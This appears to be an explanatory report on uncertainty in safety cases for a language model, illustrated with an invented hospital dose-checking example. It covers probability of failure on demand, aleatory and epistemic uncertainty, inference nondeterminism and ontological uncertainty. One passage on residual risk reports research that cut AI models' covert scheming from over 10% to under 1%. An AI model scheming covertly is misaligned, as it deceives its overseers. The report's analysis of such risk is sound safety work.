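# Is Learned-Model Behaviour a Distinct Kind of Uncertainty for Safety Cases?

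## Safety cases, residual risk and what makes a kind of uncertainty distinct

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Organisations that build or run dangerous equipment write safety cases so that someone else, often a regulator or a customer, can check their reasoning. These organisations also have to state what is unknown about the system. Engineers usually sort these unknowns into kinds (chance, lack of knowledge, gaps in the analysis, unclear requirements) because they handle each kind differently. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, and large language models are the best-known example. Their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by engineers, which has raised the question of whether it introduces another kind of uncertainty.

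### Claim, argument and evidence

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, a glossary entry that reproduces Defence Standard 00-56, gives a widely quoted definition of a safety case as a structured argument and a body of evidence that together provide "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe in a given application and operating environment. Because the definition includes the environment, a case for one hospital does not automatically hold in another.

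A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the pump shuts off before the pressure reaches ten bar". Evidence includes test results, calculations and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim, and it is the part that people leave out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published framework for AI safety cases because the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A run of failed attacks in testing supports such a claim only if the testers tried hard, the tests resembled real attacks and the model behaved in the tests as it would in use. Writing these conditions down lets a sceptic challenge each one.

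Arguments also differ in strength. Guidance in the Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* generally ranks deterministic arguments, such as a formal proof, highest, followed by statistical estimates with a stated confidence level, independent review, and indirect support such as the competence of the staff. Deterministic arguments are hard to make for foundation models. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to be difficult to apply to general-purpose neural networks, because people have long doubted that these methods are practical even for much simpler software.

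The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to the same source. They have since spread to offshore oil and gas, aerospace, car making, healthcare, high-rise building and, recently, driverless cars. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as following a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk and, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), that it drives at least as well as a competent human.

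AI developers have moved in the same direction, with reservations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", arguing that the emergent complexity at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

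### A constructed example

This report uses one example throughout, in which the hospital, the model and all the numbers are invented. A hospital uses a language model to check medication orders. When a doctor enters an order, the model reads it together with the patient's record. If the dose looks dangerous, the model flags the order to a pharmacist, who decides what to do. A failure is a dangerous order that the model does not flag.

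England has two clinical risk standards for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use the product, such as hospitals. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to share a Clinical Safety Case Report with the hospital. The same service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is legally required. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states more exactly that health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, and that future revisions are likely to draw on stronger powers. NHS England also acknowledges that the current standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, has already worked on a related problem. Its *AI Airlock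 Sandbox Programme Report* includes a case study of SmartGuideline, a language-model product, and of ways to limit its hallucination (fluent but false output) and non-determinism (different answers to the same question).

The example is deliberately narrow. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that developers release general-purpose models without a defined operational envelope, and that the number of possible applications then makes their risk intractable to evaluate. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from driverless cars, meaning the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. A model with one task in one hospital has such a domain, or could have one, so any remaining uncertainty about it does not come merely from a failure to specify its use.

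### Hazard, fault, failure and risk

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, here a dangerous order on its way to the ward without a warning. A failure is the system's inability to do what it should within its specified limits, and a fault is the defect that causes it. Khlaaf, following an international vocabulary standard, puts human error at the start of the chain that leads to failure. For example, a programmer working on an ordinary dose-checking program misreads a drug reference and types milligrams instead of micrograms (the error). This puts a wrong limit in a table (the fault), and eight months later a dangerous order for that drug passes without an alert (the failure). The patient is not harmed if a nurse notices the mistake in time.

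Harm can also come without any failure. Khlaaf illustrates this with two requirements for a driverless car. The system requirement is that the car must get into the appropriate lane for its turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the system requirement every time and still cause crashes. In the hospital, a model that flags every dangerous order along with thousands of harmless ones never fails by the definition above, but a tired pharmacist may start dismissing its alerts.

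When the language model misses an overdose, there may be no wrong table entry to find, only a pattern spread over billions of numbers. Safety standards separate random failures, which come from physical wear, from systematic ones, which trace back to design or process, and it isn't obvious which category a missed overdose belongs in.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Engineers first try to remove a hazard altogether, then to make the harm rarer or milder. Residual risk is what remains after all the safety measures. It is rarely zero: a nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill, because radioactive material is what the plant runs on. Feakins and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which a named risk owner documents the remainder and either accepts it or pays for more reduction. British regulation sets the stopping point at "as low as reasonably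 practicable", which allows the owner to stop once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Their AI example is a training method with which OpenAI and Apollo Research cut the rate of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unintended aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A developer who deploys that model may be accepting the last percent as residual risk. (Those are rates in tests. Whether they hold in use is a further claim, and needs an argument of its own.)

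### Probability of failure on demand

Quantifying the hospital's residual risk requires estimating how often the model misses dangerous orders. The usual measure for a system that acts when called upon is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen request for its function. Here a demand is a dangerous order, since those are the only orders the model can wrongly leave unflagged.

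"Randomly chosen" conceals a second quantity, the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in use. For the pfd only the dangerous orders in it count. If $P(x)$ is the probability that the next demand is $x$, and $f(x)$ is the chance that the system fails on $x$, then

$$\text{pfd}=\sum_x P(x)\,f(x).$$

If a program always gives the same output for the same input, $f(x)$ is either 0 or 1. A language model may give different outputs for the same input, so its $f(x)$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

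Suppose there are two kinds of dangerous orders. Nine in ten are plain overdoses, of which the model misses 1 in 1,000. The rest are mix-ups of units, of which it misses 1 in 20. The pfd is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, so at 2,000 dangerous orders a year the model misses about 12. Now the hospital opens a children's ward, where doctors calculate doses by weight, and unit mix-ups rise to four in ten dangerous orders. The model is unchanged, but the pfd becomes 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0206, or about 41 misses a year if the total number of dangerous orders stays the same. A pfd therefore describes a system in a particular setting, and is close to meaningless without its operational profile.

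The residual risk also depends on how many of those missed orders a nurse or pharmacist catches anyway, and on how badly the rest harm patients. The sum above also assumes that the hospital knows the profile and the miss rates, but it only has estimates of them. How far to trust those estimates depends a good deal on how the system came to behave as it does.

### Written software and trained models

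For an older type of dose checker, the hospital requires an alert when a dose exceeds the maximum for that drug at the patient's weight and kidney function. An analyst breaks this into smaller requirements, such as where the maximum comes from and what happens when the weight is missing. A programmer writes code for each, and a tester checks the code against its requirement. Years later, an inspector can still trace a line of code to the requirement behind it. NHS England calls the traditional single pass through these steps "waterfall" development and notes that many teams now work in short, repeated cycles on small parts. That changes the size and order of the steps, but someone still decides what each piece of code should do before writing it.

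In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) describe a general development cycle in which developers study the domain, derive requirements from it, implement and deploy the system, and then repeat the process using what they learn from prototypes and from the field. The written specification is important here because established functional-safety practice treats a malfunction as a departure from it. Gansch and Adee say that a complete specification is infeasible for complex autonomous systems. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of a person told to drive from York to London, who fills in the details on the way. With an autonomous system, the machine makes those decisions.

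Developers of a foundation model start with a network whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers and train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Later rounds of training use example answers or human ratings to push the network towards the behaviour the developers want. The engineers choose the data, the scoring and the size of the network, and the hospital's supplier may add written instructions or more training on medication orders. But nobody writes code for each required behaviour, such as a rule for the maximum dose of methotrexate. If the model catches a methotrexate overdose, it does so because of how training set the numbers, and the practical way to find out whether it does is to test it on methotrexate orders.

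The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Hospitals test written software too, its requirements can be wrong, and Khlaaf points out that large conventional systems already seem to behave non-deterministically. Foundation models can also have some design evidence, since their developers can document what they trained them on and why. Feakins and colleagues want much more of this evidence. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it failed to crash in tests. That seems right, but knowing how a model was designed is less useful for predicting what it will do. An engineer who knows a wing's design can calculate roughly what load will break it, while an engineer who knows a model's training data and method can say much less about whether it will catch a particular order. A safety case for the model therefore has to rely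 more on tests.

### The question and three tests

Suppose the model catches every dangerous order in a long trial. The hospital still does not know whether it will catch the next one on the ward. That doubt could come from chance, too little data, something relevant that the trial left out, or the lack of an agreed definition of "dangerous". It may also be something that comes with learned behaviour and that none of these descriptions captures. Which explanation the safety team accepts affects whether it collects more data, widens the analysis or rewrites the requirements. It also affects whether the team records the doubt as a number in the residual risk or as an open objection in the safety case.

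A new technology does not by itself bring a new kind of uncertainty. An engineer who does not know how often a valve sticks has the same kind of uncertainty as one who does not know how often a pump stalls. To distinguish a new kind of uncertainty from a familiar kind about a new technology, this report uses three tests of its own, which are not an established standard.

1. What is unknown is different.
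2. What would reduce the uncertainty is different.
3. The uncertainty has to enter the calculation or the argument differently.

Under the test of what is unknown, a difference in subject matter is not enough to make two uncertainties different in kind. For both the valve and the pump, the engineer has already named the event but does not know its rate, so the two uncertainties count as one kind.

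Classifying uncertainty by what would reduce it follows Gansch and Adee's reasoning. They add a third category, doubt about what a model leaves out altogether, to the usual pair of chance and lack of knowledge because the categories "require different means for reduction". The classification depends on how specifically the remedies are described. Describing the remedy as "find out more" would put nearly all ignorance in one category, while specifying the test rig each component needs would give every component its own. A useful level of detail lies somewhere between these and distinguishes observing more of the same from changing what one looks for.

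*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) offers a precedent for distinguishing uncertainties by their place in the calculation or argument. It separates uncertainties inside an analyst's chosen frame of variables and categories, which can be treated formally, from uncertainty about whether the frame is adequate. An uncertainty counts as distinct by this criterion if handling it in the usual place would give a wrong number or hide a doubt that the reader of the safety case needs to see.

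A candidate has to pass all three tests to count as distinct. This is a demanding standard, and someone who only wants a convenient heading for a hazard checklist could reasonably set a lower one. A candidate may also pass some tests and fail others. If learned behaviour calls for new remedies but still enters the risk calculation as an ordinary unknown probability, a subdivision of an existing category would be enough.

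## The division between chance and lack of knowledge

Engineers call uncertainty aleatory when they treat it as chance and describe it with a probability distribution. They call it epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge that more evidence could reduce. The words come from the Latin *alea* (dice) and the Greek *episteme* (knowledge), though machine-learning researchers mostly write "aleatoric" instead of "aleatory". Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing whether a coin will land on heads or tails with whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can look up the answer only to the second.

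### A coin of unknown bias

Most practical cases mix the two. Take a bent coin that lands heads with some fixed probability, its bias, which nobody knows. Suppose that every bias from 0 to 100% seems equally plausible before the first toss, and that about 70% of the tosses then come up heads. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives these figures:

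| Tosses so far | Heads | 95% range for the bias | Chance that the next toss is tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5% to 97.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 7 | 39% to 89% | 33% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 67% to 73% | 30% |

Uncertainty about the coin's bias is epistemic, and more tosses reduce it. As the tosses accumulate, the estimated chance of tails on the next toss settles at 30%. The uncertainty that remains is aleatory, because more tosses cannot reduce it. In the hospital, the rate at which the model misses unit mix-ups is like the bias. A longer trial gives a better estimate of that rate, but the pharmacist still cannot predict which mix-up the model will miss tonight.

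Confusing chance with lack of knowledge can make a forecast badly wrong. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, point out that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. When a coin's bias is known, the result of one toss does not change the chance of a head on the next, but when the bias is unknown, a head on the first toss is evidence about the bias and raises the chance of a second head from 1/2 to 2/3.

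Now suppose the hospital thinks that the model's pfd is either 0.001 or 0.02, with equal probability. The average is 0.0105, which gives an expected 21 misses over 2,000 dangerous orders a year. But the hospital will see either about 2 misses or about 40, and hardly ever 21. An analyst who used the average and treated misses as independent would wrongly expect a total between about 12 and 30. If ten hospitals use the same model on similar orders, either all of them will have few misses or all of them will have many.

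As long as the description of the coin stays fixed, chance and lack of knowledge pass the three tests for being different kinds of uncertainty. Chance concerns the outcome of a toss, while lack of knowledge concerns the rate of heads. More tosses reduce only the uncertainty about the rate. An analyst who treats that uncertainty as chance gets the spread of outcomes wrong.

### In the world or in the analyst's model?

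In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) note that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the aleatory uncertainty would have become epistemic. They conclude that the distinction is unambiguous only within a particular model of analysis. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen define an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory if the modeller foresees none. Under these definitions, two competent engineers could label the same uncertainty differently without either making a mistake.

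Hüllermeier and Waegeman show how this happens in machine learning. When a single feature describes the data, two classes may overlap, and in the overlap even the best prediction is only a probability. Adding a second feature can separate the classes completely. Something similar could happen in the hospital. The model misses 1 in 20 unit mix-ups, and the misses look random until a pharmacist notices that every missed order had "mcg" typed directly after the number, without a space. Once the team records the spacing, the miss rate is close to 100% for orders typed this way and close to zero for the rest, so most of the apparent chance is gone even though the language model hasn't changed.

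Some engineers instead treat the division as a feature of the world. For Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, aleatory uncertainty is a property of the structure under study, such as variation in its materials and loads, while epistemic uncertainty "belongs to the observer". In their example, a structure's strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and its load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a normal distribution, the load exceeds the strength with a probability of about 0.0027. But the engineer has only estimated the means and standard deviations. If the true mean strength is 45, the probability is about 0.010, nearly four times as high. Li and colleagues therefore want engineers to keep uncertainty about these estimates separate from the variation in strength and load, for example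 by reporting a range of failure probabilities.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Li and colleagues accept that any statistical description of the wind rests on limited records, which introduces epistemic uncertainty. Once the variables are fixed, both camps can do the same calculation, whether or not the wind is inherently random. For a trained model, the view that the label depends on the analyst seems more useful. Structural engineers know from long experience which variables matter for steel and wind, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a language model reads medication orders, so what looks like chance depends heavily on what the team happened to record. A safety case that describes a miss rate as aleatory should list the features of the orders that the team examined.

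Separating chance from lack of knowledge takes work. National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews a US earthquake hazard committee's method, which requires separate treatment, and estimates that handling uncertainty would take up much or even most of the effort in a study that followed it. A team can first check whether the labels matter, as PNNL, a US national laboratory, did in a nuclear safety report by asking whether a study's insights change when analysts categorise its uncertainties differently. Some practitioners consider the ambiguity unimportant if the insights relevant to a decision stay the same. It matters for the ten hospitals, because the labels determine whether anyone plans for a year in which all of them do badly.

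### Location, level and nature

Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, argue that analysts who use models to advise policymakers should ask more about an uncertainty than whether it comes from chance or lack of knowledge. They describe each uncertainty along three dimensions: location, level and nature.

Location is where in the analysis the uncertainty arises. It may be the context (what the analysis includes and how it frames the problem), the structure of the model or its computer code, the inputs, or the parameters. Uncertainty from all of these accumulates in the result. The "model" here is the analyst's, which for the hospital is the pfd formula, not the language model. The miss rates are parameters of that formula, and the mix of orders is an input. The decision to count missed warnings and ignore false alarms is part of the context.

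The level of an uncertainty is its position on a scale from complete determinism to total ignorance. At the statistical level, the hospital can put a probability on a miss. Under scenario uncertainty, it can list things that might happen, such as the supplier replacing the model, but cannot say how likely they are. Under recognised ignorance, it knows that it does not understand the mechanism, for instance why the model misreads certain orders. Under total ignorance, it does not know that there is anything it has failed to understand.

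Nature is the familiar division between chance, here called "variability", and lack of knowledge, called "epistemic" uncertainty. Separating nature from level is useful because "epistemic" covers very different situations. A miss rate known to within half a percentage point and a mechanism that nobody understands are both gaps in knowledge. Running the same trial for longer gives a more precise miss rate, but may not help explain the mechanism.

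Walker and colleagues also point out that focusing on statistical uncertainty assumes the data represent the circumstances in which the analyst will apply the model. Where they do not, deeper uncertainty dominates and statistical uncertainty deserves less attention. If the hospital runs its trial on adult wards and then uses the model on a children's ward, even a narrow 95% range for the miss rate describes only the adult wards.

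Research does not always reduce uncertainty. Walker and colleagues note that it may reveal unsuspected complexities, so uncertainty described as "reducible" may not shrink with further study. They also concede that it can be hard to tell what further research could reduce. Some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they put "technological surprise", which includes a technology's unexpected side effects, under variability, though it looks at least as much like ignorance. The term "ontological uncertainty" may also confuse readers of safety engineering. Walker and colleagues report that some authors use it to mean variability, while safety engineers such as Gansch and Adee use it for doubt about what a model leaves out.

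### The division as a formula

Machine-learning researchers have a version of the division that produces numbers. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when the odds are even. The researcher then considers a set of plausible trained networks instead of a single one. The networks differ in their parameters $\theta$, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and each carries a weight for how plausible it is given the data. For an input $x$ and an answer $y$,

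$$\underbrace{H[p(y\mid x)]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction. The aleatoric term is the average of their separate entropies. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters. It measures how much less uncertain we would be about the answer, on average, if we learned which network is right.

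Suppose two equally weighted networks assess one dose. Network A gives a 90% probability that the dose is dangerous, and network B gives 10%. Their average is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the aleatoric term is 0.47 bits and the epistemic term is the remaining 0.53. If both networks had given 50%, the total would again be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric. The averaged prediction is the same in both cases, but in the first, more data could show which network to trust.

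The result depends on which networks are in the set. Suppose A and B both learned from adult records, and both give a 2% probability of danger for a child's dose that is in fact ten times too high. The total is only 0.14 bits, and the epistemic term is zero because the networks agree. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two kinds of epistemic uncertainty. Approximation uncertainty is doubt about whether training found the best network in the set, and model uncertainty is doubt about whether the set was the right one to search. The formula can reflect the first, but it has no term for a mistake that every network in the set shares.

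Assembling a set also takes a lot of computation. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, class the methods that train several complete networks as computationally demanding, and report that most later work on large language models has turned to approximations that need less computation. A hospital that licenses one model has a set of one, for which the epistemic term is always zero, however little the hospital knows about the model.

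A more basic problem is that the formula measures how uncertain the networks' predictions are about the order, while the safety team's doubt is about the language model. The predictions can show little uncertainty even when there is good reason to doubt the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of an image classifier that wrongly labelled a photograph "stone wall" with 87.63% confidence. A low entropy score for an order may help a pharmacist decide what to look at first, but it is evidence that the model has read the order correctly only if separate tests show that low scores go with correct answers.

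### Definitions that contradict each other

The entropy formula is one of several ways to define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, review seven schools of thought about the two terms and find direct contradictions among them. For example, a learner might have ruled out every possibility except two, that the answer is certainly yes or that it is certainly no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining candidates, as in the entropy formula, but close to zero if it means the number of candidates, since only two remain. Another school measures how far the input lies from the training data, which the example does not specify.

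Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. When someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data they collect. One school calls this error aleatoric, because nothing can reduce it as long as the model is a straight line. Another calls it epistemic, because the analyst could switch to a curve. As Kirchhof and colleagues point out, the choice matters in practice because a team that labels an error irreducible may stop looking for a better model.

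They also cite measurements by Mucsányi and colleagues, who estimated the two quantities separately using the entropy formula and a range of other methods. The rank correlations between the two estimates were between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 means that both rank the inputs identically. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog version of the same argument, adds that this held for all twelve methods tested. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at recognising inputs unlike the training data, a task meant for the epistemic estimates.

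This is strong evidence against treating the two scores as separate measurements, but weaker evidence against the distinction itself. The plotted example comes from image classifiers, and two estimates can move together because the estimators are poor. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that even for a simple linear model the total uncertainty does not split into two parts that sum to it. In the bent coin example, doubt about the bias is still easy to distinguish from doubt about the next toss. The correlations weaken the case that the same difference can be measured from a neural network's outputs.

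Kirchhof and colleagues' other objection is that the two-way division does not suit systems that hold a conversation. Suppose a doctor orders 10 mg of methotrexate without saying how often. For arthritis the usual schedule is once a week, and the same dose every day can kill. Even a very capable model cannot work out from that text alone what the doctor meant, so the uncertainty looks aleatory. But if the model can ask the doctor, the uncertainty is reducible and therefore epistemic. Once the model has no more questions to ask, any remaining uncertainty is aleatory again, and it becomes epistemic if the model comes up with another question. They propose studying "underspecification" uncertainties, which arise when a user leaves out information or does not make the task clear.

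Nguyen-Hien and colleagues start from the same difficulty but keep the division. They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments can reduce, and count a question to the user as an experiment. They use this definition to identify a mistake in earlier work by Hou and colleagues, who labelled the uncertainty in ambiguous questions aleatoric while proposing to reduce it by asking for clarification. The disagreement is about whether a label is still useful when it changes with the available tools. In a safety case it probably is, because the case can list the tools. A reviewer can check the claim that an uncertainty is "irreducible, given the text of the order and no contact with the doctor". Kirchhof and colleagues ask only that authors say exactly what they mean by the terms, not that the terms be abolished.

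### The same order, two answers

A doctor orders an overdose and the model flags it. The doctor cancels the order, enters the same text a minute later, and gets no warning. The difference looks like chance, and some of it is randomness that the supplier chose to add.

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software around it then usually samples, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely tokens. The supplier can switch sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token.

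A model's answers may vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gave 80 different answers when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City".

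Thinking Machines traced the variation to the size of the batches in which a server handles users' requests. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software arranges additions differently for batches of different sizes. Because computers round their numbers, the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A small rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses. When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of the replacement routines.

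For the pfd, sampling counts as chance, and $f(x)$ already allows for an order that the model misses on only some runs. But switching sampling off would not necessarily make the hospital safer. Suppose the model answers with a single token, "flag" or "pass", and gives "flag" probabilities of 95%, 60% and 30% on three overdoses. With sampling, it misses 1.15 of the three on average. Without sampling, it always flags the first two and always misses the third, so it misses exactly one. The average has barely moved, but the third overdose now gets through every time anyone enters it. With sampling on, the hospital could run each order three times and alert the pharmacist if any run flags it, which would catch the third overdose about 66% of the time, at the price of more false alarms. (If the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the effect of switching sampling off is harder to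 predict.)

Variation between runs is a minor part of the safety problem. The more serious problem is not knowing which orders the model is unlikely to flag, because we lack knowledge about what it learned. This uncertainty would remain even without any random draws, just as deterministic failures in ordinary software can still surprise its users.

Batching is another case where the label depends on the analyst. The load on the server is random to the hospital, but the company that runs the server can see it on a screen. The load also varies with the time of day, so it is hard to treat as independent chance. If the hospital runs its trial overnight on a quiet server, none of the test orders may go through in the large batches of a Monday morning. The effect is probably small for most orders. When the Feynman answers first diverged, only 8 of 1,000 differed from the rest, and both versions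 described his birthplace correctly. The effect could matter for an order on which "flag" and "pass" are nearly tied. The hospital can test under realistic load or ask the supplier for the slower routines.

Ou and colleagues find the two-way division too crude for language models, so they sort the variation in outputs by where it enters: the input, the parameters, the token probabilities or the process that picks tokens from them. This list is more useful to an engineer looking for something to fix. They also compared 21 methods of estimating uncertainty on trivia, mathematics and programming questions. The two that did best overall work by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how well its answers agree. Such a method could warn the pharmacist about the order that the model flags on one run and passes on the next. It would miss an overdose that the model passes on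 every run, which the hospital will find only by testing the model with orders that a pharmacist has already judged dangerous.

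## Ontological uncertainty, or what the analysis leaves out

Ontological uncertainty is doubt about what an analyst's list of possible outcomes leaves out. Any probability calculation needs such a list before the analyst can put numbers on the outcomes, so it can include only outcomes that somebody has thought of. Similarly, a pharmacist who writes test orders can include only the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of.

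### Two planets and an unsuspected third

Gansch and Adee, engineers at Bosch who study automated driving, explain the idea with an imaginary universe that contains only two planets. Both are perfectly uniform, so a physicist can treat each one as a point. The physicist could model this universe by using Newton's laws and the planets' starting positions and speeds to calculate every later position exactly. Or the physicist could ignore the laws, observe the planets many times and work out how often each one appears in each region of space.

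In the model built from frequencies, a planet's position at a given moment is a matter of chance, so the uncertainty about it is aleatory. This model also has epistemic uncertainty, because a limited number of observations gives only rough frequencies. The Newtonian model treats planets as points, so it has epistemic uncertainty if the planets are really lumpy. The laws still hold, but points no longer represent the planets accurately. A better model would add up the pull of every part of each planet, and the physicist would need to know where the mass lies to build it.

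Then the planets move in a way that neither model allows, because there is a third planet. The possibility of such an omission is ontological uncertainty, which Gansch and Adee define as "complete ignorance in the model of a relevant aspect of the system". Refining the masses or frequencies of the two known planets would not help, so the physicist has to add the third planet to the model.

Real astronomers have been in this position. They found Neptune in 1846 because Uranus kept departing from its calculated path. Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, but the search for another hidden planet failed, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the discrepancy. In both cases, astronomers could tell from the discrepancy that something was missing, but not whether it was a planet or a better theory of gravity.

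Gansch and Adee concede that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty concerns its correctness. They add that the degree of surprise at new behaviour helps to tell the two apart. This doesn't settle every case. For example, a physicist who is unaware that a planet's shape matters has also left out something relevant, even though adding it looks like a refinement.

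### Four ways of coping

Gansch and Adee sort the ways of coping with uncertainty into four groups:

- Prevention means keeping the system simple or restricting the conditions in which it operates.
- Removal means finding gaps in the developers' knowledge and closing them, through safety analysis during development or by observing the system in use.
- Tolerance means designing the system to stay safe despite the gaps, for example with overlapping sensors or with components that report their own uncertainty.
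- Forecasting means estimating how much uncertainty remains, so that someone can decide whether to release the product.

They generally recommend prevention first. They consider tolerance "hardly able" to cope with ontological uncertainty, because developers can build in only what they know, and they think removal during use works better. Yet they also write that a system needs tolerance to deal with unforeseen scenarios. Both statements can be right, depending on the scenario. A radar may detect an obstacle that nobody imagined and that the camera's software ignores, but a second camera that learned from the same pictures as the first will probably ignore it too.

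The drawback of removal during use is that users are the first to encounter the unknown hazard. A hospital could limit the harm by running the model silently beside its existing checks for a few months and comparing the results before anyone relies on it.

### Completeness in nuclear risk analysis

Nuclear engineers have a different name for much of this problem. A probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor identifies how equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause accidents, and calculates how often those accidents would damage the core. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that the assessment itself represents the uncertainty due to chance. It divides the remaining uncertainty, which is epistemic, into three types.

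Parameter uncertainty is about numerical values, such as the failure rate of a component that has hardly ever failed. Model uncertainty is about how to represent something, such as how a coolant pump's seals behave after cooling stops. Completeness uncertainty is about contributors to risk that the assessment leaves out. Drouin and colleagues accept that there is arguably no precise line between parameters and models, but they keep the two types separate because analysts treat them differently.

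Drouin and colleagues further divide completeness uncertainty into known and unknown omissions. A known omission may be a missing earthquake analysis, or accidents during shutdown that the analysts left out. The analysts can then extend the assessment or carry out a bounding analysis, which shows that even the worst credible outcome would add negligible risk. A credible outcome is one that relevant experts can believe and that has a sound technical basis, so the method depends on an expert having thought of it. Drouin and colleagues say that bounding analysis works only for known omissions, and they leave unknown ones to other methods such as safety margins. Their guidance on completeness also includes monitoring the plant and correcting what goes wrong.

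"Completeness uncertainty" is broader than "ontological uncertainty". An analyst who leaves out shutdown accidents to save money knows about the gap, so Gansch and Adee would not call it complete ignorance. For omissions that nobody has recognised, the advice is similar under either term. Analysts should watch the system in operation and not expect the methods for listed hazards to cover unlisted ones.

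### Knight's risk and uncertainty

Economists often trace the idea of unquantifiable doubt to Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, who called measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. Knight distinguished three situations. A gambler can work out the odds of a fair die by reasoning. An insurer can estimate the chance of a fire from the records of roughly similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has only an "estimate", because there are too few similar decisions to calculate the odds from. Knight treated the difference between the insurer and the manufacturer as a matter of degree, since nothing is wholly unique, and added that the manufacturer would probably put rough odds on the estimate anyway.

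In *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, Langlois and Cosgel (1993) argue that Knight's concern was with not knowing how to classify outcomes in the first place. They reject the most common reading, in which risk means known probabilities and uncertainty means unknown ones. An insurer and a homeowner agree on what it means for the house to burn down, but people in business may not know which categories will matter.

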